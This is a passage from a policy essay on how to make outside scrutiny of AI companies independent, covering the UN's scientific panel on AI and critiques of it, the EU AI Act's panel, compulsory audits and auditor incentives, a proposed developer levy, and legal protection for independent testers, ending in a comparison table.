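Pouget and colleagues argue that no single institution can meet all the demands on an international assessment. Governments are more likely to accept conclusions that they helped to write, but each extra participant slows the work. Many countries care more about missing out on AI's benefits than about advanced systems escaping control, so a report that every country values must cover many topics and may lose focus. Peer-reviewed studies are more rigorous than companies' unpublished data but less current.

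AI has been compared with climate change, on which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) advises governments. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for a government to disown the conclusions later. But each cycle takes five to seven years, which may be too slow for AI, given that ChatGPT didn't exist at the end of 2021. Critics have also accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach agreement.

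One proposal is to have two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad process with governments closely involved, and a separate group of scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes could host the second report. The two groups would share some advisers and attend each other's meetings, but neither would need the other's approval.

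The proposal seems right about the trade-offs, but two reports could also let governments choose which one to believe. If the scientists call a danger urgent and the UN calls it uncertain, a government that would rather not act can quote the UN. The proposal came from a workshop of people in AI policy, some of whom worked at institutes that might contribute to such reports and so had a mild vested interest in seeing more of them produced.

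### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has since set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and member states made the appointments. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. This arrangement is closer to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues had advised against because they feared it would weaken the content on risk without winning governments' support.

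The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves readers unable to judge how independent the panel is of either industry or states.

On industry, critics object that the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. It names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

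It is unclear whether governments can change the panel's text or whether the panel sets its own agenda. Its reports also have to be ready in time for a UN meeting on AI governance. This deadline gets the reports to people who can act on them, but it also ties their timing to diplomats' schedules rather than to the state of the evidence.

Tucker and colleagues say the panel hasn't given the public enough information to rule out capture by companies or governments, though they don't claim that it has been captured. Their criticism is modest and fair. Publishing 40 declarations of interest would be easy, so there is little excuse for the delay.

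Their criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. The panel warns that developers assess the safety of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel may have had no better evidence, but it could still say who produced the result behind each important claim and whether anyone else has repeated it.

They also think the report pays too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophe and too little to harm from existing systems, and suggest that this reflects the interests of some prominent members. The panel could have had good reasons for its priorities, but it didn't publish them. Tucker and colleagues also have a stake in this argument, since they study AI's social effects. Dignum sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, which if anything would give her a reason to defend it.

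They recommend that the panel publish its methods and disagreements, and that a standing committee decide when a member should step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no country's money supports a particular result, and they want the scientists to be firmly separated from the UN office that provides their staff. These changes would make the panel more independent of its funders but wouldn't give it access to unreleased models.

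### Audits and other legal duties

Only a law can require a company to open its records to someone it would rather keep out. Evaluators embedded in a company by voluntary agreement can see a great deal, but the company can end the agreement.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving independent scientists a legal role. Its AI Act already provides for a scientific panel that can formally alert the European Commission to a serious risk from a general-purpose model. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. Panel members must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of interest, which is what Tucker and colleagues want from the UN. However, the Commission selects the members and decides how to respond to their alerts, so it could ignore them if it were worried about European competitiveness.

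American states could make audits compulsory. Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet on how they will work. A Californian approach relies on a registry of auditors, which can exclude people who are unqualified or who own shares in the company they examine. A registry does less to relieve the pressure on auditors to please clients if developers still choose from the list, because every developer could hire the most lenient auditor on it.

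Even an honest auditor can face strong financial pressure to soften a report. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor an expected $2 million. An audit law for AI could copy the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors by having a regulator choose the auditor and send a second team to recheck some results.

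A levy on AI developers could fund independent research. Such a levy is still a proposal, but Britain's financial regulator already funds itself through fees on the firms it supervises. A 0.01% levy on the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $72.5 million, slightly more than donors committed to METR in six months. Because the levy would be compulsory, the companies couldn't threaten to withdraw the money if they disliked a report.

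If a levy on AI companies funded independent research, the companies could lobby the government to cut it. A levy tied to their spending would also shrink when the industry did, much as gifts from their shareholders would, though a reserve built up in good years would help. Deciding who spends the money is harder, because if the levy went straight to a ministry, researchers would depend on ministers instead of companies.

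Legal protection for outside researchers would cost much less. A company's terms of use may forbid the kind of testing that reveals a dangerous fault, and someone who does it anyway risks losing their account or being sued. The proposal would protect people who test in good faith, for instance by avoiding other users' data and giving the company time to fix a fault before publishing it. The rules would have to be written carefully, because criminals could also claim to be researchers, and a company shouldn't be able to delay publication forever by saying that it is still working on a fix.

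Such protection would help most with products on sale, where thousands of people could look for problems that nobody at the company had imagined. It wouldn't have let anyone outside OpenAI read the internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. A law can grant a right to test a model without granting a right to inspect the company.

### How the designs compare

The table applies the four questions to each design. In nearly all of them, companies control access to unreleased models, regardless of who pays the researchers. The exceptions depend on legal powers.

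| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Who grants access | Who can block publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute | Donors, research councils, the university | The university, under its own hiring rules | Companies, if they choose | Normally nobody outside the research team | Slow hiring and low pay |
| Independent non-profit | Mostly donors | Its own managers | Companies, by agreement | The company, as far as the agreement allows | Loss of access; little criticism from outsiders |
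| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and AI companies | A panel chooses the projects; funders may score them | Companies; the fund can offer computing power | Depends on the grant agreement | Narrow scope and uncertain renewal |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | Companies, by agreement | The government, and companies as far as agreements allow | Political control |
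| International AI Safety Report, first edition | The British government commissioned it | The British government set the procedures | Nobody; published sources only | The chair had the final say | Lack of access |
| UN scientific panel | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Member states, from the Secretary-General's shortlist | Companies, if they choose | Unclear | Possible political control; lack of access |
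| EU scientific panel | The EU | The European Commission | The Commission can demand it | Confidentiality rules limit what members can reveal | Political control |
| Compulsory audit by a firm the developer hires | The developer | The developer, perhaps from a registry | The law | Depends on the law | Client pressure |
| Compulsory audit paid for by a levy (proposed) | All developers | A regulator | The law | Depends on the law | Political control of the regulator |
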